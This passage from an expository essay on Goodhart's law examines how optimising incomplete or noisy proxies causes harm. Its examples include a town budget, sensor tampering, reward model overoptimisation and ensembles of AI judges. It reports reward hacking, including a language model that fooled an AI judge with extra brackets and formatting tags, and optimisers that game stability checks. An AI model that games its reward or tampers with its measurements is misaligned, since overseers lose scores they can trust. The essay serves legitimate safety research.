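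Now the council runs the perturbation test, raising the weight on roads by 10% and lowering the weight on parks by 10%. The best plan becomes roughly (7.2, 4.8, 0), which still gives flood defences nothing, and the best score rises by about 0.5%, to 4.92. Because w doesn't appear in the calculation, the council gets the same figures when w is 0 and the original plan is perfect as when w is 10 and that plan loses 86% of the achievable value.

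Optimising the proxy can also leave the town worse off than before. Suppose w is 1 and the present budget is (2, 2, 8). To optimise the proxy, the council moves money from flood defences to roads and parks.

| Plan | Proxy U | True utility V |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 8) | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| (5, 5, 2) | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| (6, 6, 0) | 4.90 | 4.90 |

Moving the first four units raises true utility, because the town had more flood defences than it needed and too little of everything else. After that, true utility falls while the proxy keeps rising, and most of the loss comes from the last two units.

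### Larger changes to the same list

When a proxy has the right attributes but the wrong weights, a tester can reach the true utility by trying larger changes to the weights. The council can't, because its proxy leaves out flood defences. If it multiplied the weight on roads by 100, it would spend nearly everything on roads and still nothing on flood defences. As long as roads and parks both have positive weights, moving a unit of spending from flood defences to either one raises the score.

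Any function of roads and parks alone gives the same score to two outcomes with the same roads and parks. The council could spend 2 on each and then either put the other 8 into flood defences or burn it. Every proxy in the council's test rates these two plans equally.

A tester could instead allow perturbations that depend on anything, including flood defences, but she still learns little if she keeps them small. Suppose no perturbation may change a plan's score by more than 0.1. A perturbation can then close a gap of at most 0.2 between two plans, so the new best plan must score at least 4.70 under the original proxy. Any plan that scores this high spends less than one unit on flood defences. The truly best plan spends 4 units if w is 1 and nearly 12 if w is 10, so no perturbation this small can make it the new best plan.

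### How neglect can hide itself

Suppose someone on the council does think of flood defences and adds 0.1√c to the proxy. The best score rises by 0.25%, from 4.90 to 4.91, and the best plan now spends 0.06 on flood defences. A tester watching the scores would probably decide that flood defences hardly matter.

By the envelope theorem, the best score initially changes at a rate equal to the added attribute's level under the current plan. That level is √c, which is zero because the optimiser has already taken all the money away from c, so the initial rate of change gives no sign that the attribute was left out. Before optimisation, under the budget of (2, 2, 8), adding 0.1√c would have raised the plan's score by 10%.

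True utility changes much more than the score. If w is 10, the 0.06 units that the new plan spends on flood defences raise true utility from 4.90 to 7.33, because the first small amount spent there does the most good.

If the tester adds 0.1c instead of 0.1√c, the best plan and its score stay the same. At (6, 6, 0), the last unit of money spent on roads or parks adds about 0.20 to the proxy score, and moving it to the third item would add only 0.1. The best plan and score don't change until the weight on c passes about 0.20.

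These readings depend on where the tester sets zero for the new attribute. For flood defences, she could set it at no defences, the present level or the highest level the town could afford.

| Zero point for flood defences | Term added to the proxy | Change in best score |
|---|---|---|
| No spending | 0.1√c | +0.25% |
| Present spending of 8 | 0.1(√c − √8) | −5.5% |
| The whole budget of 12 | 0.1(√c − √12) | −6.8% |

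The three terms differ only by constants, so they lead to the same plan. The one advantage of measuring from the present level is that the council can see from the 5.5% drop that its plan cuts something the town now has. But the drop is the same size whether or not the town needs flood defences.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed that a system that optimises only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved a formal version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

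In the model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people want more of each. Each attribute has a lower bound. A constraint function that rises with every attribute limits which states are possible, so beyond some point, more of one attribute means less of another. A person gives a robot a proxy that depends on fewer than L of the attributes. The robot then changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, until the proxy approaches its highest achievable value. The person knows nothing else about how the robot will behave.

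The theorem covers any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it lists. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound. If a missing attribute were still above its bound, the robot could reduce it slightly without changing the proxy and use the freed resources to increase a listed attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

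The proof doesn't depend on how valuable the missing attribute is, so the theorem applies whether that attribute is worthless or vital. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the result is unsurprising and that the final state may even be the best one. Neth gives an example in which it is. Suppose x and y can total at most 5 and neither can be negative, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. The optimiser sets x to 0 and y to 5, which gives the highest possible true utility, 10, even though the proxy leaves out x, which people value.

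Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

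### Losses without a limit

In the council's example, the loss is limited because spending can't go below zero and √c is zero there. Suppose instead that the town measures each item by the logarithm of the amount spent on it, so that U = ln a + ln b and V = ln a + ln b + ln c. As spending on flood defences approaches zero, ln c falls without limit. In this table, roads and parks share the rest of the budget equally.

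| Spending on flood defences | Proxy U | True utility V |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |
| 0.000001 | 3.58 | −10.23 |

The last step raises the proxy by less than 0.002 and lowers true utility by more than 9. A tester who changes only the weights on roads and parks still sees nothing wrong. Adding a term for flood defences, even one as small as 0.1 ln c, reveals the omission because it makes the old plan's score fall without limit.

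Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem describes when losses like this can occur. It uses a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. For any level of true utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach at least that level must be compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own edges. This set ignores the lower bounds on attributes. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level.

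If Compactness holds and a missing attribute can fall far enough, optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually reduce true utility to or below any given level. Without Compactness, this is not guaranteed. Compactness is likely to hold when people care less about each further unit of an attribute, or when each further unit requires giving up more of the others. The logarithmic budget meets the condition.

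In the reviews that NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, published with the paper, one reviewer thought that the results depended heavily on the assumption that utility and cost rise with every attribute, and that the theorems put fairly simple intuitions into mathematics. Another objected that the model assumes an agent can carry out arbitrary tasks and actions. An agent that has no influence over flood defences can't take money from them. Neth agrees that lack of control might prevent the harm, but thinks it unwise to rely on agents always lacking that control.

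### When an omission does harm

Neth argues that Compactness is both too weak and too strong as an account of when proxies fail. In his example, people care about happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x, neither can be negative, and the constraint is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

An optimiser that maximises the proxy reduces beauty to 0 and raises happiness to about 4.25, so true utility ends at about 4.25. This is worse than starting at (3, 3), where true utility is 6, but slightly better than starting at (2, 2), where it is 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine whether optimisation does harm. It guarantees harm only when the missing attribute can fall low enough, and here beauty cannot fall below 0.

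Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lowest possible value. Suppose true utility is

1 / (1 + e^−(x + y))

which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks all states exactly as x + y does, so the optimiser makes the same mistake and ends in the same corner. Yet Compactness now fails, because every possible state has a utility above 0 and the constraint alone lets x or y fall for ever. A condition that disappears when someone rescales the true utility, without changing which states are better, cannot be what makes the proxy fail.

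Neth proposes two conditions in its place:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every possible state that maximises true utility, at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance.** In the present state, some missing attribute is above its minimum, and every possible state where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the present.

If the world settles into a state that maximises the proxy, all the missing attributes are at their minimum. Minimal Balance then implies that this state is not the best one, so regret is greater than zero. Actual Balance implies the stronger result that people end up worse off than if they had done nothing.

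The council's budget satisfies Minimal Balance for any positive w, since the truly best plan always spends something on flood defences. But satisfying the condition isn't enough to make the omission serious. If w is 0.1, the best plan spends only 0.06 on flood defences, and the regret is about 0.01.

When w is 1, Actual Balance holds for the present budget of (2, 2, 8), which is worth 5.66, because no plan without flood defences is worth more than 4.90. It would fail if the council had started with (0.5, 0.5, 11), which is worth only 4.73, because optimising even the flawed proxy would improve on that budget.

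Neth finds Actual Balance plausible for a world that is already somewhat well rounded. For instance, a department's papers now have some significance, and losing all of it would be worse than the status quo, however many papers the department published. He also notes that Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank, so neither requires a precise scale for true utility. But both conditions concern the true utility and the possible states, so perturbing the proxy cannot show whether they hold.

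Neth's results concern the state that optimisation eventually reaches, and he stresses that they don't show how soon the harm begins. To measure the harm, he compares the true utility of the final state with that of the best possible state and that of the present state. The first gap, called the regret, is 1.10 for the council when w is 1. The second is 5.66 − 4.90, or 0.76. Neth suggests comparing the regret with the cost of finding and maximising the true utility. If a proper study of the town's needs costs less than 1.10 on the same scale, the council should pay for it.

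### A complete list with the wrong trade-offs

A proxy that includes every attribute people care about can still go badly wrong. Cross and colleagues examine what they call *tradeoff proxies*, which rise with each of these attributes but may weigh them differently than people do.

The theorem uses the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states from which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. When the range of possible states is bounded, some tradeoff proxy leads every optimiser to a true utility of η or less if and only if some point on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. So if the worst point on the frontier is very bad, some proxy leads there even though it includes every attribute.

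The proof constructs such a proxy for any chosen point on the frontier. The region of improvements on that point, where every attribute is at least as good and one is better, contains no possible states. One can therefore draw a surface that wraps closely around this region and touches the possible states only at the chosen point. Cross and colleagues show how to build a continuous function that rises with every attribute and has this surface as one of its contours. Among the possible states, the function is then highest at the chosen point.

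The council's frontier is the set of plans that spend all 12 units. If w is 1, the worst of these plans spend everything on one item and are worth √12, or about 3.46. The proxy a + 0.1b + 0.1c gives positive weight to roads, parks and flood defences, but its best plan is (12, 0, 0), which is one of these worst plans. It is worth less than the 4.90 that the council gets when it forgets flood defences altogether. It is also stable, because it stays best as long as no weight changes by more than 0.45.

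Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It can spend its budget on better ingredients for fewer meals or cheaper ingredients for more. One possible proxy rises with satisfaction but is highest when the agent gives up satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as it can.

A complete list of attributes does rule out some disasters. No proxy that rewards all three items would rank wasting the council's whole budget highest, an outcome worth 0. A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst of all possible states only if some state is neither better nor worse than any other on all attributes at once. Cross and colleagues regard this as possible but not very natural. However, a rule that the council must spend exactly 12 units would meet this condition, because every plan would then have more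 of one item and less of another than any other plan. Their theorem again shows only that such proxies exist, not how likely they are.

### Losses in real decisions

The theorems show what optimisation can do to a missing attribute, but not how much people usually lose. Decision analysts have some evidence on this. In *multiattribute utility analysis*, they list a client's objectives, score each alternative on each one, and combine the scores using weights.

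Kusumastuti and John (2024), in *Consequences of Missing Objectives in Applications of Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, took models of this kind from fields such as energy planning, conservation and disaster management. They compared each original model with versions that used only some of its objectives. They looked at whether the top choice stayed the same, how much value the shorter version lost and how it ranked the alternatives. The consequences were "highly variable" and depended mainly on three things:

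- how strongly the attributes were correlated, and in which direction
- how close the competition between the alternatives was, and how widely they were spread
- how unequal the weights were

The council's example shows why correlation matters. Suppose the only plans available are (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2) and (4, 4, 4). Plans that spend more on roads and parks then also spend more on flood defences, so the proxy picks (4, 4, 4), which is the best of the three for every w, even though the proxy leaves out flood defences. When the council can divide the money as it likes, the same proxy picks (6, 6, 0), which leaves nothing for flood defences.

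This limits how much the study should reassure us about a strong optimiser. An analyst usually compares a fixed set of alternatives, and an attribute she left out may happen to be correlated with those she included. An optimiser that can create new alternatives will find ones that score well on the included attributes but badly on the omitted one. Neth suggests that this is why correlations between a proxy and its goal disappear under optimisation.

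The full model that the study uses as its standard is also a list of objectives that people wrote down. If the original analysts all forgot an objective, it is missing from both the full and shortened models, so the measured loss doesn't include the effect of leaving it out.

### Adding the attributes that people can name

A defender of the perturbation test can reply that the tester isn't limited to the proxy's attributes. She can list other things that might matter, add each one to the proxy with a large weight, and see what happens. For flood defences, this produces clear results.

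| Weight tried on √c | Flood defences in the best plan | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 4.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 5.20 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 11.76 | 34.99 |

A tester can try large weights on omitted attributes. A weight of 1 moves a third of the budget, which is an obvious change. This test works for every attribute she can name. It shows her which ones would change the plan if they mattered, and so what to ask the people who will live with the result.

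She still has to ask them. If the council tried adding a term for statues of the mayor, with the same square root and weights, it would get the same figures. The size of the change shows how the plan would respond to a weight, but somebody has to judge what the weight should be.

The tester can also only try what she thinks of, and people are bad at listing their own objectives. In three experiments, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) found that participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant, and rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. The same pattern appeared in a strategic decision at a high-tech firm. The participants recognised the missing objectives when they saw them, so they had failed to recall what they wanted, and a tester who relies on her own memory can fail in the same way.

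In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) tried several ways of prompting people to list more objectives. Giving people the names of categories increased the number of objectives without lowering their quality, as did warning them that important objectives were missing and challenging them to do better. The other methods helped less.

A longer list can reduce the loss considerably. Suppose the town has ten items to pay for, each worth the square root of what it gets, and still has 12 units of money. If the proxy lists five of them, the council loses 29% of the best achievable utility. If it lists nine, the loss is only 5%. These losses are for items that matter equally. If the one missing item has a weight of 10 and the other nine each have a weight of 1, the council loses 71%.

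Neth makes a similar point about requiring a plan to do well on several proxies at once. All of the proxies can still miss an attribute if nobody can measure it. Inverse reward design, a method that treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, at least doesn't assume that the reward includes every attribute that matters.

One could also revise the proxy's list of attributes while the optimiser works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the gain in true utility per unit of resources spent on it. They consider a robot that doesn't waste resources, and a proxy that lists the attributes with the highest sensitivities and values them correctly at their present levels. Near the starting point, any change that raises this proxy also raises true utility.

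With w at 1 and a budget of (2, 2, 8), another unit of spending adds about 0.35 to utility if it goes to roads or parks and 0.18 if it goes to flood defences. These figures are the attributes' sensitivities. Optimizing a proxy that lists only roads and parks therefore raises utility at first. At (4, 4, 4) all three sensitivities are equal, and if money keeps moving out of flood defences, theirs becomes the highest. A council that noticed this would stop there or change the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated revisions keep increasing utility as long as the robot doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react. They also show that the revisions can lead to the best possible state if each new proxy lists the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivities and the robot holds all the others constant.

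Neth and one of the NeurIPS reviewers both object that people use a proxy because they lack the knowledge this method requires. To calculate sensitivities, people need to know the true utility and be able to measure every attribute that might enter the list. Holding the other attributes constant is difficult when nobody knows what they are, and it can also be undesirable. In the reviewer's example, the proxy leaves out the height of a growing tree, and the robot would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

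Neth considers a less demanding strategy, in which people optimise the best proxy they have and stop when they notice that things are getting worse. They needn't list the missing attribute or calculate its sensitivity, but they must know whether true utility is rising or falling. Neth warns that the effects of optimisation may be delayed and that other causes may hide them. For example, a town that moves money from flood defences to roads and parks can enjoy the improvements for years before a flood.

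## How capable optimisers reach stable but bad outcomes

The council's optimiser did harm by moving money away from something nobody had listed. A more capable optimiser may also be able to change the measurements that determine its score. A plan that does this can be both the highest-scoring and the most stable.

### Tampering with shared inputs

In this invented example, a water company measures how clean its water is with three sensors that each read from 0 to 1. Its proxy is a weighted average of the readings. Under an honest plan, the company treats the water and the sensors read 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. Under a tampering plan, it leaves the water untreated and adjusts the sensors so that they all read 1. The true utility is 0.8 for the honest plan and 0 for the tampering plan.

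| Weights on the three sensors | Honest plan | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.80 | 1 |
| ½, ¼, ¼ | 0.825 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.80 | 1 |

Tampering makes every score in the average 1, so the plan scores 1 under every weighting and wins by at least 0.1. The last three rows are the corners of the set of possible weightings, so the worst plan still wins when the tester checks every corner. The tampering plan's score also stays constant while the honest plan's varies by up to 0.2, so the tester will trust the wrong plan more if she takes stability as a sign of quality.

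The proxy works well for a weak optimiser that can only adjust how the company treats the water, because cleaner water is then the only way to raise the readings. It fails once the optimiser can tamper with the sensors, and adding more sensors doesn't help if the optimiser can tamper with those too.

A measurement that the plan cannot corrupt helps if it has enough weight. Suppose a laboratory tests samples from customers' taps, and would give 0.8 for the honest plan and 0 for tampering. If the tester gives the laboratory result a weight of w and divides the rest equally among the sensors, the honest plan still scores 0.8 and tampering scores 1 − w. With w at 0.1, the score for tampering falls by 10%, to 0.9, and the optimiser still chooses it. The honest plan wins once w exceeds 0.2. The laboratory result is an omitted attribute, so a tester who only reweights the sensors never tries adding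 it.

Three sensor readings of 1 could mean that the water is clean and the sensors are accurate, or that the water is foul and all the sensors share an error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this for panels of AI judges that score a language model's responses. For any function h of the responses that averages zero, raising each response's true quality by h and lowering every judge's error by h would leave all the scores the same. So without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions, neither the scores nor the judges' disagreements can reveal an error that all the judges share.

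### Scores that level off

A score can also be stable because it has reached the top of its scale. Many classifiers add up weighted evidence to get a number z, then convert it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). The next table shows how changing z by 10% affects the scores of an ordinary plan and an extreme one.

| Plan | z | Score | Score with z 10% lower | Score with z 10% higher |
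|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.731 | 0.711 | 0.750 |
| Extreme | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.99988 | 0.99998 |

The change moves the ordinary plan's score by about 0.02 and the extreme plan's by less than 0.0001. The extreme plan's score barely moves because it has levelled off, which is called *saturation*. The score would be equally steady whether the plan was excellent or unlike anything the classifier learned from.

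Some classifiers come with a certificate of local stability, which is a proof that the label stays the same whenever the input changes by less than a stated distance. The proof depends only on the classifier, not on where the true boundary between classes lies. Suppose water is unsafe when it contains more than 50 units of some pollutant, but a classifier labels it safe up to 60. For a sample with 48 units, someone can certify that the label will stay "safe" if the level changes by less than 5. That range includes levels between 50 and 53, where the label is wrong. A classifier that labels all water safe could be certified for changes of any size.

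### Rewarding stability

A designer may reward stability by penalising plans whose scores vary or by judging each plan on its lowest score. Stability then becomes part of the proxy, and the optimiser will search for plans that have it.

In the water company case, this makes tampering more attractive. With equal weights, tampering scores 1 and the honest plan scores 0.8. If the designer subtracts the range of the readings from their average, tampering still scores 1 but the honest plan drops to 0.6, so tampering's lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

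Rewarding stability can also cause a failure that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose the optimiser can only jam the sensors at 0.75.

| Rule for scoring a plan | Honest plan | Sensors jammed at 0.75 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0.75 | Honest |
| Average minus range | 0.60 | 0.75 | Tampering |
| Average minus standard deviation | 0.72 | 0.75 | Tampering |
| Lowest reading | 0.70 | 0.75 | Tampering |

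The simple average picks the honest plan, but all three cautious rules pick the worst one. The honest plan loses under those rules because its sensors respond to real differences in the water.

These rules do protect against partial tampering. If the optimiser can jam only two of the three sensors at 1 and the third reads 0.5, the average is 0.83, which is higher than the honest plan's score. If the designer uses the lowest reading instead, tampering scores only 0.5 and the honest plan still ranks higher.

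A designer can produce the same effect without any formula by discarding plans that fail the test. Suppose 10 of 100 high-scoring plans involve tampering and always pass, while the other 90 pass one time in five. After the test, the 10 tampering plans and about 18 others remain, so the share that involve tampering rises from 10% to about 36%.

An optimiser can find bad plans that pass the stability test without representing the test, because its search keeps whatever scores well. An optimiser that models the test could also choose a plan because it will pass.

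### Reward models under heavy optimisation

The best measurements of what happens as optimisation gets stronger come from *reward models*, which learn from comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Developers use them as proxies when training language models.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) as the true utility, because human judgements would have been expensive to collect. They used this "gold model" to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

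One of their methods was *best-of-n*, in which a language model writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite. A larger n means stronger optimisation. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d · (α − βd)

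where α and β are constants for each proxy. The distance d measures how far the chosen responses have moved from the language model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and for best-of-n the divergence is

d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, where d is about 2.4. The formula then predicted the results well in a test with n up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2.

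In the simplest case of regressional Goodhart failure, where the noise is independent and normally distributed, the gold score would never fall, so the observed fall rules that case out. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or other kinds of Goodhart failure are involved.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show how much the distribution matters in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They also treat the proxy as the goal plus an independent error, and examine the options with the highest proxy scores. In most of their cases, the goal lies between 0 and 1.

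- If both the goal and the error follow bell curves, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top options shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly.
- If the error has an exponential distribution, the average goal levels off. Further optimisation is useless but harmless.
- If the error follows a power law, so that very large errors are much more common, the correlation becomes negative. The average goal rises and then falls sharply, and further optimisation does harm.

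The harm can begin under mild selection, even when the proxy closely tracks the goal. By their rough rule for power-law errors, if the proxy and the goal have an overall correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

When errors follow a power law, a stronger search can also find a plan that is more stable because its error is larger. Suppose each plan's error exceeds x with probability x^−2.5 for every x above 1, as in one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples. The average gap between the two largest errors is about 3.8 with 100 plans and about 150 with a million. If true utility lies between 0 and 1, it barely affects which plan scores highest, so the margin between the top two scores is about the same as this gap. The choice survives any perturbation smaller than half the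 margin, which is about 1.9 with 100 plans and 75 with a million. With bell-curve errors of standard deviation 1, the average gap shrinks from about 0.36 to about 0.2 over the same increase in plans.

More data about people's preferences helps, but slowly. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance and that results improved with more data, but they had no clean formula for the improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192.

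The peak gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The evidence for the square root is weaker, since log M alone explained 99.0%.

Aouad and colleagues also derive a theoretical limit. If the gold scores of different responses are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain from any policy is at most

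σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence that the designer allows and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p at 1 and no limit on K, the gain is at most 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. So 500 times as much data raises the limit by little more than a third. Once K exceeds the logarithm, optimising harder cannot raise the limit, and the designer risks over-optimisation.

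These experiments use the gold model in place of people, so they measure how one model's scores diverge from another's. None of them included a perturbation test, but they show that the proxy's score does not indicate when the gold score starts to fall.

### Ensembles that share mistakes

Training several reward models and comparing their scores is a kind of perturbation test, because each model is a slightly different version of the same proxy. This is better than changing weights by hand, since the differences come from the training process. Their scores may differ where the data don't determine the answer, and those are good places to be cautious.

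*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), by Coste, Anwar, Kirk and Krueger, found that such groups of models, called ensembles, almost always did better than a single model. With best-of-n, there was no over-optimisation when the researchers used the ensemble's lowest score or subtracted a penalty for disagreement. Using a plain average led to over-optimisation when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the same two methods reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model.

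Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion using human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes on a large body of text, with different random starting points. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on data like the training data. But on two of the three tasks, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. The disagreements grew as a language model was trained to score highly on one of the reward models. In this case, a tester who watched for disagreement would have been warned.

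The ensembles also gave better results than a single reward model. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, using the largest size of reward model, the chosen summary beat one from the original language model 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with one whose members had different pretraining. These rates were measured with a larger reward model trained on the same data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their mistakes.

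Eisenstein and colleagues found five changes in the responses after reinforcement learning that the ensembles did not prevent. A model trained to be helpful answered with lists about half the time, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists. Summaries from a model trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Summaries from a model trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. The members of the ensemble all rewarded these changes, so comparing their scores did not reveal the problem.

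Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles of reward models estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation can push a language model towards outputs where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Afrin and Shihab give formulas for the two kinds of error. Suppose J judges make errors with the same variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. Then

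variance of the average error = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

if the judges have no separate biases on a particular prompt. With five judges and σ² = 1, the two quantities always add up to 1.

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

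The panel with the least reliable average is therefore the one whose judges disagree least. Averaging the judgements of five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 is hardly better than asking one of them.

The more responses an optimiser searches, the more it exploits any error remaining in their scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the average error has variance v and tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the highest-scoring of K responses is overrated on average by at most √(2v · ln K), apart from any constant bias. When v is 0.2, this limit is about 0.96 for 10 responses and 1.92 for 10,000. When v is 0.92, it is about 2.06 and 4.12. The limit does not apply if the errors have heavier tails, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law case.

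Afrin and Shihab tested five judges on school mathematics problems with checkable answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and for about 37% of the problems at least one answer was correct. Ranking answers by the judges' average score led to a correct choice on 10% of the problems. Ranking them by their lowest score, or penalising disagreement between judges, raised this to 10.8%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The five judges together did about 3 percentage points better than single judges and overrated their chosen answers less. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so these results may not carry over to stronger models.

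### Flat regions as a sign of accuracy

Some evidence also links one kind of stability to a more accurate proxy. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that language models often exploit a reward model at sharp peaks, where a slight change in behaviour makes the reward drop. They therefore penalise steep gradients during training, which steers the language model towards flatter regions.

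Their argument has three steps:

1. Penalising steep gradients favours *flat* solutions, where small changes to the language model's parameters hardly reduce the proxy reward.
2. At a flat solution, the model rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy rewards.
3. If the true reward changes smoothly, similar responses deserve similar rewards. A large gap between their proxy rewards must therefore be an error, so fewer such gaps mean fewer errors of this kind.

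The test here perturbs the language model's parameters, not the utility function. It measures whether a slightly different policy would score well by the same proxy. Perturbing the utility function instead tests whether the optimiser would select the same policy under a slightly different proxy, and the two tests can give different results.

The theorem behind the third step also works in only one direction. It proves that sharp gaps imply at least a certain amount of error in the reward model. Without sharp gaps, its lower bound on that error is zero, which holds for any reward model, good or bad. Ackermann and colleagues say they have not shown whether their method avoids regions that are flat but wrong.

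Their measurements support the connection. They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a separate gold model as the standard. To measure sharpness, they tried 32 random changes to the parameters and recorded the largest fall in reward. During training, the steepness of the gradient, sharpness and the reward model's error fell together.

They also compared the gradient penalty with no penalty and with a KL penalty, which keeps a language model close to its original version. The first three rows of the table show how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's response to a reference response. The last two show accuracy on school mathematics problems, where an AI judge supplied the reward during training.

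| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the larger mathematics model ended up scoring far below the 37.5% it had scored before training. In the runs with the smaller model, the language model learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and new formatting tags. The gradient grew steeper as this began, so a tester who monitored it would have noticed.

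These experiments used small models and moderate optimisation. The runs on the instruction task lasted 500 or 1,000 training steps, and Ackermann and colleagues stopped training early based on the model's performance. The AI judge that scored the instruction task had also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model.

The tricks in these runs depended on particular formatting, so it makes sense that they lay at sharp peaks. Tampering with the water sensors leads to a flat region instead, because once they all read 1, small changes to how the company treats the water don't affect the score. Ackermann and colleagues warn that if a proxy has flat but incorrect peaks, the gradient would be misleading and their method could even cause a language model to exploit the proxy, though they did not observe this in their experiments. A stronger optimiser has more ways to reach such a region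 if one exists.

### Fixed objectives and growing capability

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a fixed proxy becomes catastrophic as the optimiser grows more capable. It studies objectives that depend only on outcomes. The designer sets the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns everything about the environment and picks the policy that maximises the proxy.

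They define a catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance:

- *An uninformed policy* takes no account of the environment or of what people want. A robot that runs on a random program will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm.
- *An uninformed objective* has no connection with what people want, but a highly capable agent pursues it with full knowledge of the environment. The agent may rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal, which is likely to destroy most of what people value.

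Marklund and colleagues assume that the uninformed policy does much better than the agent with the uninformed objective. They set a safety threshold between the two and call any result below it catastrophic.

Their main theorem concerns how much the proxy must reveal about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold. They measure this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. The minimum is

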